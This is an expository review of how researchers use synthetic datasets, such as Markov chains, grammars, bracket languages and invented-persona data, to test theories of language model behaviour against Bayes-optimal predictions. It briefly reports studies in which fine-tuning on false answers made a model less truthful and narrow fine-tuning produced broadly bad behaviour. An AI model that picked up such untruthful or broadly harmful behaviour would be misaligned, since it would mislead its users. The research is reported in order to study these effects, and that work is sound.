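# Using synthetic datasets with controlled structure to test predictions about real-world language model behaviour

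## What a synthetic test of a theory is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Many theories link a model's training text to its later behaviour. For example, a theory might explain why a few examples in a prompt are enough for a model to do a new task, or predict when it will repeat a falsehood. Researchers often test these theories on synthetic datasets, which are training or test data produced by a process that the researcher wrote and can describe exactly. This process, a program or probability model, is called the generator. Because the researcher knows the generator, they can work out what the theory predicts, train a model on the data and compare the prediction with the model's behaviour. The researcher usually wants to learn about a different model, the target model, whose training text came from the real world.

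Training goes like this. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. The model takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could follow. The training program looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and records −log *p*. The average over the whole text is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

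With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the right token gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over up to trillions of tokens. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. The loss has no term for truth, grammar or reasoning, so pretraining rewards them only as far as they help to predict the next token. A theory of how a model acquired them therefore has to be partly a theory of the training text.

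### What natural text leaves open

Nobody knows the process that produced natural text. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, describe training as estimating an unknown probability distribution. Without the true distribution, researchers can't compute the lowest loss that any model could reach, so they can only compare one model with another. Jumelet and Zuidema also point out that when a researcher looks for a grammatical rule inside a model and finds nothing, natural text can't show whether the model lacks the rule, the search method is poor, or fluent English doesn't need the rule.

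The properties of real text also vary together. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) studied how models learn facts about categories, such as that airplanes are fast, and whether they adjust when the context changes (an airplane with a broken engine is not fast). They used Pythia and OLMo 3, two model families with public training data. "Hamsters are nocturnal" and "blueberries are rich in antioxidants" were among the pairs the models handled worst. Plain statements of the rule made up 40% and 67% of the training-text excerpts for these pairs, against medians of about 1%. This repetition may have hurt performance, but so may any number of other differences. For example, "nocturnal" and "rich in antioxidants" are bookish phrases that people seldom use in passing. Mun and colleagues accept that their findings on these models are only correlational.

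A generator can separate properties that often occur together in natural text. The artificial languages in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (2026) contain two word categories that each occur with probability 0.40. They occur together with probability 0.16, the product of their separate probabilities, so the presence of one carries no information about the other. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) is about how narrow fine-tuning can produce broadly bad behaviour. It lists four things that are hard to isolate in natural language: subject similarity, task similarity, task difficulty and the model's pretraining history. In the paper's synthetic version, the experimenters set each of these separately.

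Test questions also leak into training text, so a right answer may reflect either reasoning or recall. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem among the basic questions of language-model theory. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) faced it in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* when they found that ChatGPT could chain arithmetic operations such as summing and cubing. They thought its training data was unlikely to contain their prompts, but they could not rule out memorisation.

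### Four steps and two sources

A synthetic test of a theory has four steps. The researcher writes a generator for the synthetic data, derives what the theory predicts for a model trained on that data, trains and measures such a model, and tests the corresponding prediction on a target model.

One theory holds that a language model infers what kind of source wrote a document and adjusts its predictions to suit. A rival theory holds that it only reproduces the overall frequency of true statements. For each document, the generator picks a careful source with probability 0.8 or a careless one with probability 0.2. The careful source's statements are true 90% of the time and the careless source's 50%, and once the source is fixed, each statement is independent of the others. The source is a latent variable, which means it is hidden and the model must infer it from the tokens. The prior is the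 probability of each source before any data are seen, here 0.8 and 0.2.

Now the derivation. At the start of a document the chance of a true statement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Suppose the opening statement is false. A careful source that errs has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and a careless source that errs has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The careless source accounts for 0.10 of the total 0.18, so its probability is now 0.56. This updated figure is the posterior. One false statement has taken the careless source from one chance in five to better than even. To predict the next statement, weight each source's accuracy by its posterior:

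$$p(\text{next true} \mid \text{one false}) = 0.44 \times 0.9 + 0.56 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

A predictor that always does this sum correctly is Bayes-optimal, meaning no other predictor has a lower expected loss on this generator. The rival theory gives 0.82, the same as before.

In the third step, the researcher trains a model on many such documents, gives it one that opens with a false statement, and measures the probability it assigns to a true continuation. A result near 0.82 would refute the theory even in a setting built to satisfy its assumptions. A result near 0.68 would support it, and the researcher could then test it further by changing a control parameter, a property of the generator that can be varied while the rest stays fixed. For example, if the two sources are made equally common, the correct probability after one false statement drops to 0.57, and a model trained on the new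 documents should assign about that probability.

The fourth step is carry-over, from the synthetic result to a claim about the target model. The figure 0.68 cannot carry over, because the web does not consist of two sources with known error rates. The coarser prediction that a falsehood early in a prompt makes later falsehoods more likely might carry over, but only if real text has the relevant structure.

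Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They theorised that truthful sources write in recognisably similar ways, and that a model which groups these sources can separate truth from falsehood without truth labels. In their synthetic data, four agents wrote equations with invented operators, and each operator had a true meaning (say, addition) and a false one (say, subtraction). In one dataset, two agents used the true meanings at least 80% of the time and the other two at most 20%. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group to find. A simple classifier predicted from a small network's internal activity whether its answer would be true, and the predictions were more accurate when the data contained a truthful group.

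The target model was Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Fine-tuning it on true answers raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers cut the share to 10%. Ordinary question-and-answer data produced no such rise. These results fit the theory, though Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in this test, and a model could learn that without any notion of truthful sources. On a separate set of questions about misconceptions, true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while false answers still lowered it to 31%. The arithmetic experiment came after the Alpaca observations, so it can help explain the pattern but did not predict it.

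### Direction, ranking, number

Some predictions could more easily be wrong than others. In the two-source example, the weakest prediction is that a falsehood lowers the chance that the next statement is true. A coin toss would get this direction right half the time. A stronger prediction is a ranking of four cases by the chance that the next statement is true, from lowest to highest: after two false statements (0.56), after one false statement (0.68), at the start (0.82), and after one true statement (0.85). A random ordering would match this one time in 24. An exact value, such as 0.68, is the easiest prediction to get wrong.

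A model that simply continues the most recent pattern would also match the predicted direction and ranking, without any luck. Setting the generator so that both sources are true 82% of the time distinguishes this model from one that infers the source. A false statement then carries no information about the next one, so the source theory predicts no drop, but a model that continues the most recent pattern would still show one.

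In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) predicted the direction of effects on in-context learning, which is doing a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. They proposed that every training document follows a hidden concept, and that a model given examples infers the concept they share, using the same kind of weighted sum as above. From this they proved that, under certain conditions, error falls with more examples and with longer ones. Small models trained on documents from five invented concepts showed both effects. When the training data contained only one concept, the effect of examples disappeared.

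Their comparison with a real model is looser. Reordering the examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and in some settings giving no examples worked better than giving a few. Earlier researchers had reported both effects in GPT-3. Since the effects were already known and the proofs did not derive them, the resemblance is encouraging but only a weak test of the theory. One result even differs from what happens with real text. The LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, beat the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Xie and colleagues suspect that their generator happened to suit the LSTM.

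Predictions of rankings and numbers are more common where money depends on them. The survey by Gan and colleagues describes RegMix, a method for choosing the mix of training text. It relies on a predicted ranking, that the best mix for small models is also the best for large ones. "Data mixing laws" go further and predict the large model's loss from a formula fitted to small runs. Both use real text, but researchers can make either kind of prediction in a synthetic test.

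### Two neighbours

In industry, "synthetic data" usually means text that a program writes to train a better model. The SYNTH dataset in *It's All Training* (2026) is an example, with almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, generated from 58,000 Wikipedia articles. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported that starting training on patterns from grids of cells that update by simple rules gave a better result than starting on 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) found that an initial stage like this never beat pure natural-language training with the same computing budget. That dispute is about whether the data help build a better model, and data that are useless for that can still be excellent for testing a theory.

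Puzzle benchmarks are the other method that resembles a synthetic test. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026), for example, uses structured linguistic puzzles to test what language models have learned. Researchers who give such puzzles to an already trained model control the questions but not the training data, so they can establish that the model fails without learning which property of its training text was responsible.

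### From artificial grammars to small transformers

The method is older than large language models. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network, which takes its previous internal state as an input, to predict the next letter of an invented sequence. He put the consonants b, d and g in random order, then replaced each b with "ba", each d with "dii" and each g with "guuu". The network's error was high at each consonant and low at each vowel. Elman knew that nothing could have predicted the consonants because their order was random, whereas a high error on natural text might mean that the network was poor.

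In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained the same kind of network on 60,000 strings from a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had published in 1967. The trained network then sorted 70,000 random strings, only 0.3% of them grammatical, into grammatical and ungrammatical without a mistake. Its internal states fell into groups that matched the nodes of the grammar. But this work stopped at the third step and left its relevance to natural language for further research.

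*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the bAbI tasks, a set of 20 tasks that each isolated one skill, such as counting or simple deduction. A simulation moved characters and objects between rooms and produced short stories with questions. Weston and colleagues argued that a system that failed a task would probably fail real tasks needing the same reasoning, but that success would prove little. They called the tasks "not a substitute for real data". However, a failure could reflect a shortage of examples rather than a missing ability. Their best network failed the counting task with the standard 1,000 training questions and passed with 10,000.

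*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested networks on a synthetic dataset and then checked the result on real language. The dataset, SCAN, pairs 20,910 commands, such as "jump around right", with the action sequences they stand for. When the commands were split at random into training and test sets, the best recurrent network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When training showed "jump" only on its own and the test asked for combinations such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2% right. A small trial with English–French translation showed a similar weakness. Lake and Baroni trained a network on text in which a new word, "daxy", appeared in a single sentence pattern. The network correctly translated one of eight new patterns containing "daxy", compared with all eight for "tired", which occurred in 80 constructions in the training text.

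Lake and Baroni concluded that current networks lacked the ability to extract systematic rules. But Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, found that SCAN does not always measure the generalisation it was built for, and that models which do well on it can do badly on the reverse task of turning actions into commands. Convolutional networks, which have no recurrent loop, later did better on SCAN, though *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were still unsystematic. The 1.2% result was specific to certain recurrent networks and a certain training set.

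From about 2022, many studies trained small transformers on invented tasks, including modular arithmetic, formal grammars, linear regression and board games. Ramesh and colleagues used this approach to revisit composition. Their generator applies a chain of functions to six tokens, and they chose which functions were chained together in training, and in what order. Transformers trained on a small share of the possible chains could carry out far more new ones, which is evidence against generalising the SCAN result. When every training chain used the functions in the same order, the models failed on some other orders.

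Mun and colleagues have since applied the method in reverse, starting from the target models. To test their suspicion about flat repetition, they trained a small model from scratch on simple children's stories with added statements about two invented categories ("valins are poor", "pezzdens are fast"). After training with flat repetition alone, the model kept the basic association, but contexts that should have strengthened it did so in only 3% of checks. This agrees with the negative, mostly weak correlations in Pythia and OLMo 3. A mixture of statement types gave the best overall score, 51% against 47% for repetition. The diversity of statement types showed no consistent relation to learning in the real models, so the evidence for that result comes only from two invented categories and one small network.

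## Building data whose structure is known

A data generator must be simple enough to calculate with and rich enough to contain whatever the theory is about. Most generators in use are Markov chains, grammars, random functions or English templates, and each lets the researcher control something different.

### Families of generator

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next token depends only on the current token, or on the last few. The researcher sets these probabilities in a table, which gives direct control over the frequency of every pair, and can read the best possible prediction off it. But the table grows fast, and with a vocabulary of 500 tokens and probabilities that depend on the last three, it has 125 million rows.

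A hidden Markov model adds a latent variable, the hidden state. One table gives the probability of moving from each state to the next, and a second gives the probability of each token in each state. The careful and careless sources are a simple case in which the state never changes within a document. By setting how long a state lasts and how much the states' outputs differ, the researcher controls how much evidence a model needs to tell the states apart.

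Neither kind of chain can keep track of unlimited nesting. In "the dog that the cats chase barks", the verb "barks" agrees with "dog" across a clause that could itself contain another clause. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) handles this. It is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a string of symbols or words, and each rule has a probability. "Context-free" means that the choice of rule ignores whatever surrounds the symbol. Here is a small one:

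| Symbol | What replaces it (probability) |
|---|---|
| S (sentence) | NP VP (1) |
| NP (noun phrase) | Det N (0.8), or Det N "that" VP (0.2) |
| VP (verb phrase) | V (0.4), or V NP (0.6) |
| Det (determiner) | "the" (0.5), or "a" (0.5) |
| N (noun) | "dog" (0.5), or "cat" (0.5) |
| V (verb) | "hears" (0.5), or "chases" (0.5) |

To derive "the dog hears a cat", start with S, which becomes NP VP. The NP becomes Det N (0.8) and then "the dog" (0.5 × 0.5). The VP becomes V NP (0.6), the V becomes "hears" (0.5), and the remaining NP becomes Det N (0.8) and then "a cat" (0.5 × 0.5). The probability of the sentence is the product:

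$$0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.012$$

The grammar also determines the best prediction at every point. After "the dog", the next word is "that" with probability 0.2, "hears" with probability 0.4, or "chases" with probability 0.4. Since an NP can contain a VP, which can contain another NP, these few rules produce sentences nested to any depth. Some researchers draw the rules at random, level by level, to study how error falls with more training data.

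The latent variable can also be a random function. For each sequence, the generator draws a new function, such as multiplication by a random number *w*, and lists inputs with their outputs. A model can predict the next output only by inferring *w* from the earlier pairs. The researcher controls the class of functions, the noise and the number of examples.

Researchers make templated English by filling slots in fixed sentences, such as "Alice is ___". Because the words are ordinary, researchers can give this data to a model that has already learned English. Biographies of invented people and generated arithmetic problems are usually templated.

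### How designs go wrong

A generator should produce far more cases than a model can memorize. There are only 9,409 ways to add two whole numbers below 97, so a small network can memorize them all without learning to add. With twenty-digit numbers, there are about 10<sup>40</sup>. A large dataset can also have less variety than its size suggests. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) found that 59% of the stories in TinyStories, a popular collection of children's stories written by language models, contain the phrase "once upon a time". It also found that, in the weights of a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, the strongest link from one token to the next was from the start-of-story marker to "once".

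Each control parameter should change only one property of the data, but this is hard to arrange. In the grammar above, raising the probability of a "that" clause from 0.2 to 0.4 produces more nesting but also lengthens the average sentence from 5.4 words to 6.9. If a model then did worse, either change could be the reason.

Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on altered versions of English with rules that no human language has. The models learned these less well than ordinary English. In one version, a marker for singular or plural stood four words after the verb, and in the comparison version it stood right next to the verb. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objected that the two versions differed in two ways at once, because the four-word rule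 involved counting and also separated the marker from the verb. Human languages often link distant words, but these links depend on phrases rather than word counts. A fairer comparison would therefore use a marker that is also separated from the verb, but whose position depends on phrase structure.

The data should also offer no shortcut to the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) generated logic puzzles in templated English for *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Each puzzle gave some facts about Alice and some rules (for example, that if she is smart and cautious, she is sad) and asked whether another adjective applied to her. The generator assigned the adjectives at random, so their meanings were no help. But in one of the datasets, most puzzles with more than 40 rules had the answer "true", so a model could beat chance by counting rules. Adding a rule can make a conclusion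 provable but never unprovable, so almost any natural way of sampling such puzzles will produce this correlation. Zhang and colleagues removed it for puzzles of up to 80 rules, but other statistics were also correlated with the answer, and they argue that removing all of these correlations together is infeasible.

Finally, the researcher has to say in what sense the test cases are new. Zhang and colleagues generated logic puzzles by two methods. The first drew facts and rules at random and then worked out the answers, while the second assigned the answers and then drew rules to fit them. Either method can produce any puzzle in the set. When they trained BERT, a Google model from 2018, on puzzles from the first method, it got 95.5% of unseen six-step puzzles from that method right, but only 57.3% of those from the second. After training on both kinds, it got 95.6% of the mixture right, but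 a slight change to the second method cut the score to 55.2%. BERT is large enough to solve every puzzle, since Zhang and colleagues built by hand a set of weights with which it does so. If they had tested only on unseen puzzles from the training method, they could reasonably have concluded that BERT had learned to reason.

### Exactness against realism

The small grammar above makes every probability computable, but its sentences are nothing like a real document. In 2023 Jumelet and Zuidema tried to generate more realistic sentences while keeping the probabilities computable. They used an algorithm to estimate a PCFG from 500,000 sentences in a corpus of books, which a program had already parsed into grammatical trees. A plain PCFG picks the noun and the verb separately, so it can't represent the fact that dogs are more likely to bark than cats are. The algorithm therefore splits each grammatical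 category into finer ones and keeps the splits that make the observed sentences noticeably more probable. This increased the number of categories from 96 to 718, and the finished grammar had 2.5 million rules and 54,497 distinct words. Jumelet and Zuidema then sampled 7.5 million sentences from it as training data.

They measured models by perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. To find the lowest perplexity that any model could reach, they needed the grammar's own probability for each next word. This is the total probability of all sentences that begin with the words so far plus the new word, divided by the total for all sentences that begin with the words so far:

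$$P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}) = \frac{P(w_1,\dots,w_i,\dots)}{P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},\dots)}$$

The lowest possible perplexity was 183.1, measured on a sample of 1,100 words because the program was slow. A small GPT-2-type network reached 192.8, so its cross-entropy loss was only about 0.05 above the minimum. BERT-like models, which fill in a missing word using the text on both sides, came less close. The best of them reached 71.1, compared with a lowest possible value of 63.9.

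Word frequencies in the generated sentences followed much the same curve as in the original ones. However, a GPT-2-type network trained on the 500,000 original sentences reached a perplexity of 115.0. Real sentences were easier to predict, even with far fewer of them to learn from, so the grammar must have lost cues that a model can use. The difference in loss is about 0.52, ten times the gap between the network and the floor, though the comparison is rough because the test sentences differ. Jumelet and Zuidema did not identify the missing cues.

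Eldan and Li (2023) designed *TinyStories* to have the grammar and simple reasoning of ordinary English without its enormous range of facts. They listed about 1,500 words that a small child would know. For each story, they picked a verb, a noun and an adjective at random from the list, such as "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write a story using them. They sometimes added requirements such as a dialogue or a bad ending. In their examples, a model with 28 million parameters trained on these stories continued a story more sensibly than GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

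Eldan and Li could steer the vocabulary and plot of TinyStories, but the distribution of the stories is whatever GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 happened to produce. Nobody has written down that distribution, so the lowest attainable loss is unknown. It is also uncertain how well the steering works. Finke and colleagues built a replacement, SimpleStories, in which each story is labelled with the topic, theme, style and narrative feature they had requested. When they had a language model guess the labels from the finished stories, it got 49% of the topics right but only 14.5% of the styles. Classifiers that used the internal activity of models trained on the stories did better, so the text carries more of this information than the first test showed. Still, requesting a style gives much weaker control than a grammar rule, which holds in every sentence. TinyStories can't test a theory that predicts an exact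 loss, but it may be the better choice for a theory that predicts only the direction of an effect, because applying the result to real text takes less extrapolation.

### Training on invented languages, testing on real ones

Comparing word frequencies checks only the properties the researcher thought to count. A broader test of whether generated data share structure with language is to train a model first on the generated data, then on real text, and see whether the first stage helped.

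Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, built datasets with known structure from invented languages of 500 tokens each. In NEST, tokens come in pairs like brackets, and the most recently opened bracket always closes first. In CROSS, the pairs may cross. The distances between partners in CROSS are drawn from those found in NEST, so the two languages differ in nesting but not in how far apart related tokens are. REP consists of random ten-token blocks, each repeated once, and RAND is random throughout. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on a billion tokens of one language, then fine-tuned them on Wikipedia in English, Japanese or Basque. In all three, CROSS helped most, then NEST, then REP, with RAND last. Making 1% of NEST's pairs follow the CROSS rule lowered perplexity on real text by an average of 5 points, and making 10%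 follow it lowered perplexity by 9.

This result counts against the view that recursion, the nesting of phrases inside phrases, is the one thing a language learner must start with. It doesn't show which aspects of language the crossing pairs help with, because perplexity combines grammar, meaning and everything else into one number.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, proposed an explanation for such rankings. A helpful language, they hypothesised, has hierarchical structure and is also simple enough for a transformer to learn in a way that extends to longer strings. For the second condition they used C-RASP, a restricted programming language whose programs a transformer can always carry out. They called the initial stage "pre-pretraining" and compared four languages:

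| Language | Hierarchical? | In C-RASP? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets, 64 types | Yes | Yes | Lowest loss on English |
| Nested brackets, 64 types | Yes | No | Second |
| Nested brackets, 1 type | Yes | Yes | Helped, but less |
| A string and its copy | No | No | Did not help |

The best and worst languages match the hypothesis. The middle two are in the reverse of the predicted order, but vocabulary size may explain this, since the language with one bracket type has only two tokens and the others have 128. For a 1-billion-parameter model, about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets reduced the total training data needed to reach a given loss by 33%, from 1.63 billion to 1.10 billion tokens.

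Hu and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. Training on random strings made the later model worse, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. Data that matched the bracket data's frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples, but didn't follow the bracket rule, helped less than real brackets. In the last experiment, they found the half of the model's attention heads (the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another) that mattered most for brackets. After training on English, the model worked better with only these heads than with a random half. They concluded that the model reuses what it learned about brackets to handle the hierarchical structure of English.

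In an earlier experiment, Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, trained a 60-million-parameter model on a task called Set, which is to copy a sequence and leave out any token that has already appeared. Across six practical tasks, this gave 65% of the benefit of pretraining on natural text, compared with 49% for a bracket language. They then kept only the average and spread of each block of weights from the Set model and drew new random weights to match, which still gave 39%. Part of the gain therefore came from starting with weights of a suitable size, not from structure. Hu and colleagues' imitation data probably control for this in part, since training on them should also bring the weights to a suitable size.

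*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested the grammar explanation on models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. Crossing brackets still helped at this scale. At 3 billion parameters, they raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points, while the same number of initial steps on ordinary text added only 0.2. But if brackets teach grammar, the models should also get better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Ten of the 12 combinations of model size and training text showed a stable gain on the benchmarks, and only one showed a stable gain in grammar. The models' ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text improved in all 12 combinations, and the gain was stable in seven.

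Yamaguchi and colleagues then tried other first stages at the 3-billion size. Patterns from cellular automata, which contain no nesting, raised scores by 1.2 points, nearly as much as brackets. Set, which had done well in 2022, lowered scores by 7.2 points. They attribute the gains to practice in finding a specific earlier position. The model must find a closing bracket's partner or an automaton cell's previous state, whereas for Set it needs only a running record of which tokens have appeared.

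An explanation based on looking back through the text fits better than one based on grammar, but Yamaguchi and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results, and it leaves some findings unexplained. With the training text of OLMo 3, brackets improved list repetition in the 3-billion-parameter model but did not change its benchmark average. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that carried over only some parts of a network from the synthetic stage to the next. For natural language, the parts that mattered were the MLP layers, which process each token separately. This fits poorly with the explanation, because the attention layers are the ones that look back through the text.

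A gain of this kind shows that something a model learned from the generated data is useful on real text. With good controls, it can also show which property of the generator was responsible. It doesn't show that real text has that property. Training on brackets, for example, helped with almost no sign of better grammar. The size of the gain also isn't a fixed measure of how similar the two kinds of data are, because training on Set went from helping a lot to hurting a lot when the type of network and the later training changed.

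Transfer can also be easier in one direction than in the other. Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, use this asymmetry to separate similarity from complexity. If two languages are similar, a model trained on either should adapt easily to the other. If one has all the patterns of the other and some of its own, adapting should be easy only from the richer to the simpler. They trained small models on one language, then retrained only the layers that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers on another. A model that moved from crossing to nested brackets had a loss 0.2 higher than a model trained on nested brackets from scratch. In the other direction the gap was 0.6, so crossing brackets are the richer language. The gap was 1.6 from nested brackets to the simple English of TinyStories, and 0.5 from English to nested brackets.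 English is richer, as expected, but the 0.5 gap is too large for English to have all the patterns of the bracket language.

All of these experiments retrain the network on the second language, so the first stage may help partly by making the weights easier to train. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) removed that possibility by never training on real text. Its generator invents a new "language" for every training sequence. It connects between 8 and 32 nodes at random, gives each one a random function of the nodes that feed into it, and runs the system forward with a little noise. At each step, eight of the nodes each supply one binary digit of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. Some nodes change only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which links distant bytes. Random Markov chains and hidden Markov models used all 256 byte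 values about equally often, unlike real text. The new generator matched real text on this and several other statistics.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion of these bytes, froze its weights and gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte, the same as random guessing, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language, after a million bytes of context. Since the weights never changed, the model must have picked up the patterns of each language from the prompt alone. In Bayesian terms, the generator's language is the latent variable, and each further byte sharpens the posterior.

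This success is hard to attribute to anything specific to language. The same model encoded computer code at 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for PPMd, a standard compression program that counts recurring patterns. It also beat PPMd on recorded speech, piano music and proteins. On DNA it scored 1.94, barely better than the 1.99 of a program that only counts pairs of neighbouring bytes. This looks like a general ability to find patterns, much of which a simple counting program also has. Real text also indirectly influenced the generator, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose its training settings by how well the resulting models did on natural language. The Wikipedia scores therefore do not test a prior that they had fixed in advance.

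## Computing the best possible prediction and comparing the model with it

Anyone who writes a generator also chooses its prior, so they can compute the best possible prediction at every position in the data and compare it with the model's prediction. In the example with careful and careless sources, the best possible prediction after one false statement was a 0.68 chance of a true one.

### Why the posterior gives the lowest loss

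Let *c* be the tokens so far, *p*(*y* | *c*) the probability under the generator that the next token is *y*, and *q*(*y* | *c*) the model's probability for it. The generator's probability is an average over the values θ of the latent variable, weighted by the posterior. Statisticians call it the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, c)\, p(\theta \mid c)$$

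The model's expected loss after *c* splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid c)\log q(y \mid c) = -\sum_y p(y \mid c)\log p(y \mid c) + \sum_y p(y \mid c)\log\frac{p(y \mid c)}{q(y \mid c)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the generator's own prediction, the uncertainty that remains however good the model is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *p* to *q*, the extra loss that arises when *q* differs from *p*. The KL divergence can't be negative, because the logarithm curves downwards, so the average of log(*q*/*p*) is at most the logarithm of the average of *q*/*p*, which is at most log 1 = 0. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs the posterior predictive distribution. This holds for every *c*, so it holds for the whole dataset.

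In the two-source example, a model that still gives 0.82 after a false statement has a loss about 0.06 nats above the minimum. A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits, the unit with base-2 logarithms.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, point out that this theorem holds for any architecture, so it can't be used to determine whether a given network will learn the best prediction. Training can stop before the loss reaches its minimum, or the network may be unable to represent the function. The loss also doesn't constrain the network's predictions in contexts that the generator never produces.

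### Two ideal predictors

The simplest task in their study is to infer a one-to-one mapping. The generator draws a random mapping that sends each of *V* symbols to a different symbol, then lists inputs with their outputs, never repeating an input. When the model has seen *k* − 1 pairs, *k* − 1 outputs are no longer possible for the next input. The other *V* − *k* + 1 are equally likely, so the ideal uncertainty is

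$$H(k) = \log_2(V-k+1)\ \text{bits}$$

With four symbols, this is 2 bits for the first output, then 1.58, 1 and 0. The last output is certain because only one symbol is left.

A hidden Markov model takes more work, because the hidden state can change between tokens. Let *T*(*r* → *s*) be the probability of moving from state *r* to state *s*, and *E*(*s* → *o*) the probability that state *s* produces token *o*. The forward update turns the old probability of each state, *b*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, into the new one, *b*<sub>*t*</sub>:

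$$b_t(s) \propto \Big[\sum_{r} b_{t-1}(r)\,T(r \to s)\Big]\,E(s \to o_t)$$

The sum updates the old beliefs to account for a possible change of state. Multiplying by *E* then gives more weight to the states that were more likely to produce the new token, and rescaling makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the source of a document switches between careful and careless with probability 0.1 after each statement. After a false opening statement, the careful source has probability 4/9. The possible switch changes this probability to 4/9 × 0.9 + 5/9 × 0.1 = 0.456. If the next statement is true, the weights are 0.456 × 0.9 = 0.410 for careful and 0.544 × 0.5 = 0.272 for careless, so the careful source now has probability 0.410/0.682 = 0.60.

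### Two measures of error

Agarwal and colleagues mostly report entropy error, the average absolute difference between the entropy of the model's prediction and that of the ideal one. It's easy to interpret, but it measures only how uncertain the model is, not which answers it gives probability to. In the four-symbol mapping, after the single pair A→C, the ideal prediction for the next input gives one third each to A, B and D. A model that gives one third each to A, B and C has the right entropy, even though C is no longer possible. Its KL divergence from the ideal is infinite, because it gives no probability to D.

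Even a KL divergence of zero on the next token doesn't determine what the model believes. Someone who thinks a coin is fair and someone who thinks it is equally likely to have two heads or two tails both predict heads with probability 0.5, and their predictions differ only after the first toss. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) investigate a trained model's beliefs by having it continue a sequence many times. They compute the latent variable (the share of heads, say) from each long continuation, and the distribution of the results estimates the model's posterior. For a small transformer trained on coin tosses, both the prior and the posterior recovered this way were close to the exact ones. In a regression task, the posterior recovered on some prompts from outside the training distribution matched neither of the two candidates. Aswadi and colleagues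 can't tell whether the model or an assumption of their method caused the mismatch.

### The wind tunnel experiments

Agarwal and colleagues call tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" if they have an exact posterior and far too many possible hypotheses to memorise. Their mapping task has 20 symbols and so about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible mappings. Their hidden Markov task has five states and five tokens, with new probability tables for every sequence. Each sequence has a header that encodes its tables, so the model doesn't have to infer them and only has to carry out the forward update.

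A transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within 8.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> nats of the ideal on new inputs in the mapping task, and one with 2.68 million came within 1.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> nats on the hidden Markov task. These figures conflict with the total variation distances reported in the same paper, 0.027 and 0.018. Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which here allows only 0.020 and 0.007. Even if the reported distances are the correct figures, less than 3% of the probability was in the wrong place.

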